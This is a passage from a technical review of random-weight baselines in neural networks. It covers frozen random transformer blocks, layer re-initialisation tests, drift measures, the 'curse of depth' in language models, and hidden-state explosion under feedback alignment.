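On these tasks, a wide transformer with random blocks matches or beats a fully trained one of the same width, so training the blocks does not improve accuracy. Training only the readout gives far worse results on three of the four tasks, so the older readout-only controls for feedback alignment can be weak.

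The random blocks do useful work in retrieval, because the answer is stored at another position and a network without attention could not find it. In one network, Zhong and Andreas found that a head (a separate unit of attention) in the first random block linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second linked the question to the matching value. Fully trained transformers often solve the task in the same two steps. Zhong and Andreas also tested transformers whose attention only summed all earlier tokens. These reached 17.7% on retrieval and 26.4% on decimal addition, but 97.3% on parentheses, so a high score on parentheses is weak evidence of sophisticated computation.

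One explanation is that a wide random network already computes many different functions, each on its own small set of directions in the hidden state, and that training the embedding picks out directions on which the network computes the function the task requires. In a test of this explanation, random transformers of width 512 imitated small target transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 32, which suggests that random blocks can only reproduce computations that need few dimensions.

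Width 16 may fail partly because its attention output is weaker. A random square matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ multiplies a vector's length by about σ√d, where d is the width. Zhong and Andreas used the same initial standard deviation at both widths, and a token's content passes through two such matrices in attention. Relative to the normalised input, the narrow network's attention output is therefore about 64 times weaker than the wide network's. Training can partly offset this by changing the size of the embedding, but the two networks differ in the scale of their blocks as well as in the number of available directions.

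Random blocks do much worse when a task requires storing many arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers of width 128 to memorise 262,144 random associations. The fully trained network memorised 80.5% of them, while the one with random blocks memorised 4.5%. The random network had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

Language modelling falls between these extremes. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained one of width 32. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random transformer had about 10 million trainable parameters, compared with about 0.7 million for the narrow one. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but its stories made little sense. Random transformers with four blocks had higher losses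 than those with two.

Bogoychev had run a similar comparison on news text in *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020). A fully trained language model had a perplexity of 37.4. Training only the embeddings, which also served as the readout, gave 131.7, and training only the blocks, with random embeddings, gave 118.4. Training both parts therefore gave a much lower (better) perplexity than training either alone.

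The result was quite different for translation from Turkish to English. Bogoychev scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). The full model scored 24.3. The model with trained embeddings and random blocks scored 4.4, while the one with random embeddings and only the attention layers trained scored 21.5. How much we learn about the task from beating random blocks therefore depends on the setting, and a baseline's score on language modelling is a poor predictor of its score on translation.

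### Random blocks as a control for a pretrained model

Random blocks can also show whether blocks trained on one kind of data are useful for another. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, froze six consecutive blocks from Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model. A trained interface of about 6 million parameters fed bit strings into the blocks and read the answers out. The control replaced the Gemma blocks with six random ones of the same width, initialised in the style of GPT-2, an older language model.

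The tasks were copying a string, adding binary numbers and running Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The table shows the fraction of wrong bits on sequences of length 30, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Random blocks, each seed | Frozen Gemma blocks | Gemma seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283, 0.308 | 0.181 | 6 |
| Binary addition | 0.380, 0.379 | 0.209 | 3 |
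| Rule 90 | 0.474, 0.493 | 0.252 | 2 |

The preprint lists results for two seeds of the random control, although its discussion of limitations mentions three. With so few seeds, the size of each gap is uncertain, but Gemma's blocks do better than the random ones on every task. Both sets of blocks stay frozen, so the comparison also avoids the problem Yosinski and colleagues found, where only one side of the comparison has to train around fixed layers.

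Rule 90 is a good test of what the random blocks add, because no linear function of the two neighbours can compute it. At length 20, the longest used in training, Gemma's error was 0.0002. The two random stacks had errors of 0.459 and 0.486, and a network with identity blocks had 0.496. On this task, random blocks were barely better than no blocks, despite their great width.

Bektursun also tried random weights in Gemma's own architecture, but rejected them as a control. Gemma leaves out the usual scaling of attention scores, so with random weights each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Yet this network did better on Rule 90 than the GPT-2-style control. Its error was 0.278 at length 10 and 0.362 at length 20, against 0.422 and 0.462 for the control. None of these figures is close to Gemma's, but they show that two reasonable random baselines can differ by more than 10 points.

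Beating random blocks also doesn't make the pretrained blocks a good choice for a task. Bektursun trained a two-block transformer with 6.4 million parameters from scratch. At length 30, it had an error of 0.068 on copying and 0.164 on Rule 90, both lower than Gemma's. Gemma's blocks did much better on associative recall, where the small transformer did little better than guessing.

### Choosing what to compare with

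A null model is a comparison network that lacks the property under test. Trained blocks can be compared with at least four null models, and outperforming each one rules out a different explanation of the network's accuracy.

| Null model | Explanation that a clear win rules out | Explanation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the input | A weighted sum of the inputs is enough | Some nonlinear part outside the blocks does the work |
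| Identity blocks | The embedding, normalisation and readout are enough | Random blocks would do as well |
| Near-identity random blocks | Training the two ends is enough, with the blocks as they started | Random blocks with larger outputs would do as well |
| Larger-scale random blocks | Strong random features are enough | Training failed to make use of the random features |

The top three are almost the same model in ResMLP, so running all of them adds little, but they can differ greatly in a transformer. ViT-Mini with identity blocks would score at chance, so random blocks are a much more demanding comparison.

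Bogoychev compared random and identity-like components in the translation model. Freezing the attention layers at random weights and training everything else gave a BLEU score of 22.3. When the frozen attention matrices were diagonal, so that they copied each coordinate instead of mixing them, the score fell to 19.4. The trained parts had evidently used the random mixing. For the feed-forward layers, random weights scored 23.2 and diagonal ones 22.9, a difference too small to show that random weights helped. (Bogoychev describes the diagonal feed-forward layers as slightly better, but their reported score is lower.) Within a single block, one part may therefore supply random features while another could be close to the identity with little loss.

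The right scale for the random weights depends on the claim. An experimenter who wants to show that training improved the blocks from their starting point should keep the network's own initial scale, even if that makes the baseline nearly linear. Showing that no untrained stack would do as well requires looking for the strongest one, by trying several scales and tuning the training of the embedding and readout for each. For ResMLP, Hao and colleagues' results with backpropagation show that training improved the blocks, but not how much of the 20-point lead a better random stack could recover.

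## Putting random weights back into a trained network

One way to test whether a trained network depends on what a layer learned is to train the whole network, then put random weights back into that layer. A frozen-block baseline differs in that it keeps blocks random from the start.

### The procedure

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced the test. It has four steps:

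1. Draw the starting weights of all D layers, save a copy, train the network and measure its test accuracy.
2. Overwrite the trained weights of one layer with random ones, leaving every other layer as it is.
3. Measure the accuracy again without any retraining.
4. Restore the trained weights and move on to the next layer. Repeat with other random draws and other trained networks.

The random weights can come from two places. Let θ_d^0 be the weights of layer d before training and θ_d^T its weights afterwards. Re-initialisation puts the saved starting weights back, so the network runs with

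(θ_1^T, …, θ_(d−1)^T, θ_d^0, θ_(d+1)^T, …, θ_D^T)

Re-randomisation uses a fresh draw from the same distribution instead of the saved initial weights θ_d^0. Neither set of weights contains anything learned from the data, but the other layers began training with θ_d^0 in place and were never trained with the fresh draw.

A layer is critical if resetting it ruins the network's accuracy. The 2019 paper calls layers that tolerate a reset "ambient", and Zhang, Bengio and Singer's 2022 journal version calls them "robust". No fixed threshold separates critical layers from robust ones, but Zhang and colleagues found the contrast sharp enough not to need one.

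### Which layers tolerate a reset

The simplest network in the 2019 paper classified handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 256 units and no residual connections. Re-randomising any layer reduced its accuracy to chance level, but re-initialising did serious damage only in the first layer. The upper layers became more robust as the network got wider, though this trend was less clear on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset. In VGG networks, which are plain convolutional networks, the early layers were also critical and the later ones tolerated re-initialisation.

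In the digit network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between a layer's robustness and how far its weights had moved from their starting values. Staying close to those values therefore does not seem to explain why some layers are robust.

In residual networks, the critical layers were spread through the whole depth. Each stage of a ResNet begins with a block that changes the size of the signal, so the block cannot simply copy its input forward. These first blocks tended to be critical. Most of the other blocks tolerated re-initialisation, and those that did also tolerated re-randomisation. The final linear layer, which has no path around it, tolerated re-initialisation but not re-randomisation.

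Re-initialising any one block other than the first in its stage did little damage on average. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-152's error from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet rose more, from 34.74% to an average of 38.54%, with large differences between blocks. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reproduced the main pattern on ordinary images and found ResNet-50 on ImageNet much more sensitive to resets.

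Resetting several blocks together can do far more damage than you would expect from these averages. In a ResNet with four stages of four blocks, Zhang and colleagues put random weights into one randomly chosen block in one, two or all four stages. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.6%, 89.1% and 88.2%, or about half a point per block. But when they reset every block after the first in each stage, the deeper ResNets lost their accuracy. Resetting every other block did much less harm. A network can therefore lose fewer blocks at once than the number that are individually robust.

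### Why the original draw can matter

Shuffling the 512 units of a trained hidden layer, without reordering the next layer's weights to match, makes accuracy collapse. The layer still computes the same 512 features, but the next layer applies its weights to the wrong ones. Replacing the layer's weights with a new random draw causes the same mismatch. Re-initialisation, which returns the layer to the weights it had before training, can avoid the mismatch because a unit with its starting weights may still respond to roughly the same inputs as the trained unit did.

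If a network still performs well with a layer reset to its initial weights, but not with new random weights in that layer, it needs little of what the layer learned in training. It still needs the layer itself, because the later layers depend on the particular random projection that the initial weights produce.

A 2026 preprint by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, measures the difference on 100 digit classifiers. Each had five hidden layers of 512 units and no residual connections, and their average accuracy was 96.8%. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of test images on which the reset network predicted the same digit as the original.

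| Layer reset | Starting weights: change | Same digit | Fresh weights: change | Same digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | −39.9 | 57.4% | −86.9 | 10.2% |
| Second hidden | −6.3 | 91.7% | −86.7 | 10.4% |
| Third hidden | −1.9 | 96.2% | −86.6 | 10.5% |
| Fourth hidden | −1.4 | 96.8% | −87.4 | 9.7% |
| Fifth hidden | −1.7 | 96.3% | −87.0 | 10.1% |
| Output | −7.0 | 91.0% | −86.8 | 10.2% |

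Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but giving any of them fresh random weights was as harmful as doing so in the first layer. The agreement figures show that the network also kept most of its predictions after re-initialisation. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a reset network could be just as accurate while making different mistakes.

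Mason-Williams and colleagues then compared the outputs of the original and reset layers. Each unit in these layers outputs zero unless its input is positive, so they counted how often a unit was active in one version and inactive in the other. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two versions disagreed more often, with an average rank correlation of about −0.78. They also changed the signs of the fresh weights to match those of the starting weights, leaving the magnitudes alone. This brought the layer's output closer to the original layer's and improved accuracy. They take the result as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains a smaller one that could be trained to the same accuracy.

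There may be a simpler explanation. The starting weights were uniform between −a and a, so copying their signs onto fresh magnitudes gives weights whose cosine with the starting weights is about

(a/2)² / (a²/3) = 0.75

This is an angle of about 41 degrees, compared with 90 for an ordinary fresh draw. For inputs spread evenly over all directions, a unit would disagree with its starting version on about 23% of them instead of 50%. The copied signs may therefore help only because they bring the weights closer to the starting ones. A useful control would be fresh weights with the same cosine to the starting weights but fewer matching signs.

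The choice of reset matters much less in some other networks. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) applied both resets to speech recognisers. Re-initialisation usually gave slightly fewer word errors, but the pattern across layers was similar. Mason-Williams and colleagues reset single weight matrices in Pythia-1B, a language model whose starting weights are public. The intact model predicted 47.7% of next tokens correctly. Resetting the first feed-forward matrix of a block reduced this on average to 33.3% with starting weights and 32.2% with fresh ones. The two resets differed even less for the other kinds of matrix, and all the differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty. The residual path probably reduces the difference, and long training may also have left little of the starting weights to preserve. The similarity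 between resets is convenient because most released models come without their starting weights, so they can only be re-randomised.

### How training changes which layers are critical

Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, tested fifty ResNet-50 models with the same architecture and essentially the same ImageNet training data, but different training methods. They re-randomised one layer at a time and compared the class probabilities before and after on 10,000 images. If p(x) is the original list of probabilities for image x and p_d(x) the list after resetting layer d, then

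criticality of layer d = average over images of [1 − cos(p(x), p_d(x))]

Probabilities are never negative, so the score runs from 0 to 1. It can be computed without correct labels, and it can change even when accuracy doesn't. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reset changes these to 60% and 40%, the chosen class stays the same but the image contributes about 0.11. A high score therefore means that the output changed, but not necessarily that accuracy fell.

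The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in all fifty models, but no layer was unimportant in all of them. One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which blends the training photographs with fractals and similar patterns. Three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels before training the classifier, made the early layers slightly more critical and left many unimportant layers in the last three stages, while a fourth, SimCLRv2, left none there.

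Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, raised average criticality, and stronger alterations raised it further. The detailed results show that most of the increase was in the first two stages, and that the last stage became slightly less critical. The paper's abstract describes this pattern as the opposite of the self-supervised one, but these results show that the two are less opposed than that.

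Models that depended on more layers were not more accurate. The rank correlation between criticality and accuracy was −0.46 across all the models, or −0.17 without the adversarially trained ones.

The scores for some layers are very uncertain. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged three random draws and report a standard error of up to 45% on a few layers. Three numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above 33 percentage points, so the 45% may be a standard deviation or a percentage of the mean. Either way, one draw can leave the predictions nearly intact while another changes most of them, so resetting such a layer only once gives little information about it.

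Their procedure also left the batch normalisation layers unchanged, and at test time these layers use statistics stored during training. If a trained filter's output had a spread of 0.2 and its random replacement's output has a spread of 1, the next layer receives a signal five times as large as the one it trained on. This may be why *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* found that resets did more harm with batch normalisation than with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current input.

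### Lost computation and mismatched inputs

The batch normalisation problem is one example of the test's main weakness, which is that a drop in accuracy combines the effect of losing what the layer computed with the effect of giving later layers unfamiliar inputs.

Resetting layers to weights saved partway through training gives one sign of mismatch. In some of the ResNet-50s that Zhang and colleagues trained with batch normalisation, many layers did worse with their weights from after the first pass through the data than with their untrained weights. If performance dropped only because a reset layer lost what it had learned, partly trained weights should have done at least as well as untrained ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early training makes large changes and that later training brings the layers back to a more robust state.

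Mason-Williams and colleagues' results on larger networks also suggest that lost computation is not the only cause of the damage. A ResNet-34 block has two sets of filters in sequence, and the feed-forward part of a transformer block has two matrices. Re-randomising either one destroys the function the two had learned together, so if lost computation were the only cause, the damage should be similar whichever one is re-randomised. The table gives accuracy after re-randomising one set of filters or one matrix in a single block, averaged over blocks.

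| Network | Original | First one reset | Second one reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.3% | 2.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 79.1% | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| Pythia-1B, next token | 47.7% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-2, next token | 39.1% | 34.9% | 35.4% |

The difference is 34 points for ResNet-34 but within the uncertainty for GPT-2. After the first reset, the trained second matrix still writes in directions that later blocks respond to, but its inputs are scrambled. After the second, the block adds a random vector to the stream, perhaps a small one. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from what the reset block adds, as well as from the loss of its trained output.

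The most direct check is to keep the random blocks fixed while the rest of the network trains. Zhang and colleagues kept every block after the first in each stage at its starting weights throughout training. In ResNet-152, this freezes 46 of the 50 blocks. They also trained networks without those blocks. The table gives error rates.

| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset, average | Blocks frozen during training | Blocks removed before training |
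|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 loses only 0.6 points when 46 of its blocks keep their random initial weights throughout training. Resetting the same blocks together after training does far more damage. Since the task hardly requires those blocks to learn anything, most of that damage must come from disrupting how the trained layers had adapted to each other.

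On ImageNet, by contrast, freezing the blocks at random weights lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 4 points, so training them was worthwhile. Keeping the random blocks was still much better than removing them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy depends on the random projections. This holds for their two deeper networks, but ResNet-50 did better with the blocks removed than with them frozen. The team trained all of these networks without batch normalisation, which made them considerably less accurate on ImageNet than standard ResNets.

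The baseline of Hao and colleagues avoids the mismatch in the same way, since its other parts are trained with the random blocks in place. Resetting blocks after training can show what a particular finished model relies on, and it doesn't require training another model, but it can't show whether the blocks needed to learn.

### Randomising 24 blocks of TabPFN-3

A reset can also show whether a pattern inside a network comes from its learned weights or from its architecture. *When Does Depth Help?*, a preprint by Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), uses resets this way on TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table. The model receives labelled rows along with the rows to classify and predicts without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Its first stages turn each row into a vector of 512 numbers, 24 in-context-learning blocks process these vectors, and a decoder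 produces the predicted class.

Gong and colleagues tracked effective dimensionality, the smallest number k of principal directions that together hold at least 90% of the variance in the hidden states:

(σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ_i²) ≥ 0.9

Here σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the singular values of the centred hidden states, from largest to smallest. In the pretrained model, this number rises in the early blocks and falls near the output. On the four datasets used for the control, its peak was 2.9 to 7.5 times its value after the first block and 2.1 to 3.3 times its value after the last.

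Randomising all 24 blocks while keeping the trained embedding stages and decoder brought both ratios to 1.00 on every dataset. Randomising the whole model gave the same result. The rise and fall therefore depend on the learned weights, not just the architecture. A mismatch between the random blocks and the trained decoder can't explain the change, because the hidden states are measured before they reach the decoder.

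Gong and colleagues limit their claim to the settings they tested, and other random stacks might behave differently. Random blocks whose outputs are small relative to the residual stream would leave the dimensionality nearly constant, so larger random weights might give a different profile. The two ratios compare only the peak with the two ends, so they wouldn't detect a dip in between.

The comparison doesn't include accuracy for the randomised models, and the flat profile is a poor guide to it. In the pretrained model, effective dimensionality fell by about 10.6 over the last six blocks, while the accuracy of a small classifier trained on the hidden states rose by 0.45 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Running the randomised model with its old decoder would bring the mismatch back. To measure how much accuracy the learned blocks add, an experimenter would have to retrain the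 embedding stages and the decoder around random blocks.

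## Measuring how much each block changes the signal

Drift is the size of the difference between the hidden state before and after a block. Unlike freezing or resetting blocks, measuring drift leaves the network unchanged. It takes a single forward pass on some data, so it suits language models that would be too expensive to retrain. But drift has no fixed relation to usefulness. A block can determine a prediction with a tiny update, and training can make a hidden state's norm thousands of times larger while leaving the network less accurate.

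### The measures on a small example

Suppose the hidden state has only two coordinates and equals (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The block's relative update is ||f_l(h_l)|| / ||h_l||. The growth ratio, ||h_(l+1)|| / ||h_l||, compares the length of the state after the block with its length before. The cosine between those two states shows how far the block turned the state. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, convert this cosine into an angular distance:

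angular distance = arccos(cosine) / π

It is 0 for two states in the same direction, 0.5 for two at right angles and 1 for two in opposite directions. The table gives the measures for four possible block outputs.

| Block output | New state | Relative update | Growth ratio | Cosine | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) | (−1, 7) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
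| (2, −4) | (5, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| (−6, −8) | (−3, −4) | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The output (2, −4) turns the state by 53 degrees without changing its length, so its growth ratio is 1, the same as for a block that does nothing. The cosine has the opposite blind spot, because the output (3, 4) doubles the state and leaves the cosine at 1. The relative update can't tell that doubling from the 45-degree turn that (−4, 3) produces. It is therefore worth reporting two of these measures, and the law of cosines then gives the other:

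(relative update)² = 1 + (growth ratio)² − 2 × growth ratio × cosine

In a network with a final normalisation, doubling the state after the last block would not change any prediction. Doubling it earlier would weaken the effect of the later blocks.

Weight drift measures how far training moved a block's weights, for example as ||θ_l^T − θ_l^0|| / ||θ_l^0||, where θ_l^0 and θ_l^T are the weights before and after training. Suppose the block is a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, −1), which turns the input (3, 4) into the output (2, −4). If training adds (4, −3) to the top row, the weight drift is 5 / 2.45, or about 2. But the output for (3, 4) stays the same, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. For the input (4, 3), the same change shifts the output by 7. The effect of weight drift thus depends on which hidden states reach the block, which may be one reason Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation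 between weight drift and a layer's tolerance of resets.

Even a correct measurement of how much a block changes the hidden state can mislead about the block's importance. Suppose a readout chooses between two classes by the sign of the state's second coordinate. If the state is (10, 0.1) and the block adds (0, −0.2), the relative update is 0.02 and the state turns by about one degree, but the prediction flips.

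Small updates can also result from dividing the same change among more blocks. In *On Residual Networks Learning a Perturbation from Identity*, Hauser (2019) trained convolutional residual networks with 6 to 300 blocks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The average relative update was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks. Hauser added up the lengths of all the block outputs and called the total the computational distance. On CIFAR-10, this distance rose with depth until it levelled off at about 860, when each of the network's three stages had around 70 blocks. On the digits, it levelled off at about 490.

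Hauser proposes choosing a network's depth so that the average relative update falls below a set value. This keeps the steps small on average, but it doesn't test whether the extra steps improve accuracy. The total distance can also increase without any progress. If one block adds a vector and another subtracts it, the total grows by twice the vector's length, but the state ends where it began.

### Why late blocks in language models make small updates

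In a pre-LN transformer, a block's output doesn't grow with the residual stream, so its relative update shrinks as the stream gets longer. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows mathematically that in such a model with random weights, the variance of the stream (the average of its squared coordinates when their mean is zero) grows linearly with the number of layers, while the variance of each block's output stays constant. Suppose the embedding and every block output have length 1 and are all perpendicular. After l blocks, the stream has length √(1 + l), so it has length 10 when it enters the hundredth block, and that block's relative update is 0.10. If they all pointed the same way instead, the stream would have length 100 at that point and the relative update would be 0.01.

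Sun and colleagues extend the argument to the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. For one part of a pre-LN block, attention or feed-forward, it is

J = I + (derivative of f with respect to its normalised input) × (derivative of the normalisation)

The identity matrix I comes from the residual path. Normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation σ, so its derivative is proportional to 1/σ. As σ grows, the second term shrinks and J approaches I. For the path through the whole network, Sun and colleagues derive the bound

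||∂y_L / ∂x_1|| ≤ product over layers of (1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²)

where A and B are constants that depend on the size of the network and its weights. Each factor approaches 1 as σ_l grows.

How quickly this happens depends on the growth of the stream. Their derivation assumes that hidden states and weights are independent and normally distributed, and it gives a step of the form

σ_(l+1)² = σ_l² × (1 + 1/σ_l)

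up to constants. They place the variance between linear and exponential growth in depth, and attribute the problem to the exponential case, in which the bound on the whole product stays finite however deep the network is. But with constants of 1, the step itself gives slower growth. It adds σ_l to the variance each time, so σ increases by about half a unit per block and the variance grows with the square of depth. Late blocks still approach the identity, but only in proportion to 1/l.

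That difference matters because many small changes can add up. In the example with perpendicular outputs, each of the last 50 blocks of a 100-block network turns the state by only 6 to 8 degrees, but together they turn it by 45 degrees. So near-identity Jacobians don't imply that the second half of a network could be removed as a whole. Even a block whose Jacobian equals the identity can change the state substantially, by adding the same long vector to every input.

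### What the measurements show

Sun and colleagues trained a 12-block, 130-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps. The variance of the early blocks' outputs stayed fairly stable, but in the deeper blocks it rose sharply after about 2,000 steps and reached 175 in the last block. Training therefore added to the growth in variance that random weights produce.

Sun and colleagues also measured angular distances in released models. The distance fell below 0.2 after the eighteenth layer in DeepSeek-7B and approached zero over the final third of LLaMA2-13B. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers were within 0.2 of the layer before. They use the term "curse of depth" for the general pattern that later layers contribute something, but significantly less than earlier ones. Removing single late layers also did little damage in these models.

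By their formula, a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, which is not negligible for one block. They also report distances above 0.6 between most neighbouring layers of a modified model. Those would be angles above 108 degrees, and each of those blocks would have to add an update that more than cancels the state it received. Some of the plotted distances may have been on a different scale, so the trend with depth is more reliable than the absolute values.

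The best evidence that normalisation matters comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. Post-LN, the older design, normalises the stream after each addition, which keeps it from growing. In the post-LN model, the early layers were similar to one another and the deep layers were distinct, while the pattern was reversed in the pre-LN model.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers of the same width. The deeper models had higher variance in the last layer and Jacobians closer to the identity. The researchers also replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best imitates it. Their usefulness score, the share of layers for which this raised the model's loss by more than 10%, fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32.

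The paper's results table gives different counts, with all 12 layers effective in the shallowest model and 18 of 32 in the deepest, which would give scores of 1.00 and 0.56. By either set of counts, the share of effective layers falls with depth while their number rises. The extra layers improved the models, but inefficiently. Perplexity fell slightly, from 13.72 to 13.47, while the deepest model had about two and a half times as many parameters as the shallowest.

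### Whether controlling the variance puts late blocks to work

If late blocks contribute little because the stream grows, limiting its growth should make them useful. Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In the 130-million-parameter model, it held the last layer's variance to about 25 and lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76. It also improved larger models, including one with 7 billion parameters, where it lowered training loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

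Lower variance explains less of this gain than it seems to. Scaled initialisation, which starts some of the weights smaller in deeper networks, left the last layer's variance about as high as in the ordinary pre-LN model. But it still lowered perplexity to 26.04, achieving about 70% of LayerNorm Scaling's improvement. In an image transformer, a version of LayerNorm Scaling reduced the variance from more than 3,000 to less than 150, but accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

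The scaling also may not make late updates larger relative to the stream. Reducing the variance from 175 to 25 makes the stream about 2.6 times shorter, but in layer 12 the scaling divides the block's input by 3.5. If the block's output shrinks in proportion and its weights stay the same size, its relative update falls by about a quarter. Any increase must come from larger weights learned in training or from updates that point in more useful directions.

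Later results are mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of depth on three diagnostics, and reports that the method concentrated computation in earlier layers. The paper suggests that sensitivity to scale may explain the disagreement with Sun and colleagues. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared networks of up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-LN kept improving up to 256. The paper tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth, so a badly chosen learning rate probably does not explain the difference.

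Muhtar and colleagues looked at other ways to reduce the variance. They use "sparsity" broadly, for anything that reduces how many parts of a network interact. One example is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. In their larger comparison, it reduced the variance about threefold, raised the usefulness score from 0.81 to 0.94, and lowered perplexity from 14.52 to 13.82. The two models used equal numbers of parameters per token, but the mixture had seven times as many in total, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to lower variance.

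Varying weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, gives a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. The variance fell steadily as Muhtar and colleagues increased the decay.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Usefulness score | Effect of skipping a layer on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
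| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Moderate decay helped on every measure. The strongest decay gave very low variance but ruined the model. The ruined model's usefulness score was still 0.63, higher than the 0.53 of the working 32-layer model, because the score compares each layer with the model's own loss. A functional measure therefore also needs an outside standard of performance. The collapse did show up in the effect on later layers.

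### When the hidden state explodes

Large drift is even weaker evidence of useful work, as results for feedback alignment (FA) and direct feedback alignment (DFA) show. Hao and colleagues recorded the largest growth ratio of any block at the end of training. With backpropagation on the four-block ResMLP, this ratio was 1.0 and accuracy was 26.6 points above the frozen-block baseline. With DFA, the ratio was 1,856 and accuracy was 4.3 points below the baseline. Backpropagation evidently improved accuracy by changing the direction of the hidden state without making it much longer.

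The cause of the explosion lies in the quantity that FA and DFA minimise in each block. Given a training signal a_l, the local loss is

−⟨f_l(h_l), a_l⟩ = −||f_l(h_l)|| × ||a_l|| × cos(f_l(h_l), a_l)

When a block's output has a positive cosine with the signal, doubling the output's length doubles the reduction in the loss, so the block can always lower its loss further by producing a longer output. In DFA, as Nøkland noted, the pressure to produce longer outputs lasts as long as any output error remains.

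With FA, the hidden state grows to a length of about 10^5 instead of 10^8, even though the local loss is the same. FA's signal starts from the exact gradient at the end of the stack. The final normalisation removes length, so that gradient is perpendicular to the hidden state and does not directly lengthen it. This may explain part of the difference.

To test whether the growth depends on learning anything, Hao and colleagues trained DFA on the CIFAR-10 images with random labels, drawn afresh for every batch so no rule could predict them. The table shows one run over its first three passes through the data. The last column is the length of the final hidden state times the length of the gradient at that state.

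| Passes | Hidden state length | Gradient length | Test accuracy | Product of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.89 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 11.5% | 0.0087 |
| 1 | 1,616 | 5.1 × 10^−6 | 7.8% | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 9,768 | 8.5 × 10^−7 | 8.1% | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 14,510 | 5.6 × 10^−7 | 7.1% | 0.0082 |

The hidden state becomes more than 1,600 times longer while accuracy stays around chance. After 100 passes its length is 1.7 × 10^8, compared with about 5 × 10^8 when DFA trains on the real labels. FA reaches about 10^5 with either kind of label. The training rule therefore causes almost all of the growth, which would have occurred without any information about the task.

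The nearly constant product shows that the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the hidden state grows, because the final normalisation divides out the state's size. This gradient collapse makes DFA's cosine unreliable late in training.

Removing the final normalisation from ResMLP separates the two effects. DFA's hidden state still reached a length of about 10^7, but the gradient stayed above 10^−4. Removing the residual path, so that each block replaced the state instead of adding to it, didn't prevent the explosion either. DFA still increased the state's length from 4.69 to about 22,000 in three passes.

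### Limiting the output without repairing the signal

The penalty on squared output length works by giving the local loss a minimum. If the block could produce any vector it liked, minimising

−⟨f, a⟩ + λ||f||²

would give f = a / (2λ), which has a finite length. Hao and colleagues tried two strengths on DFA. With λ = 10^−4, the final hidden state shrank from about 4 × 10^8 to 2.3 × 10^4, and the gradient recovered to about 5 × 10^−6. The deep blocks' cosine with the gradient remained at −0.016, indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.152 only at λ = 10^−2, the setting that left DFA about a point above the frozen-block baseline. The explosion had made the cosine hard to measure, but DFA's signal was also poorly aligned.

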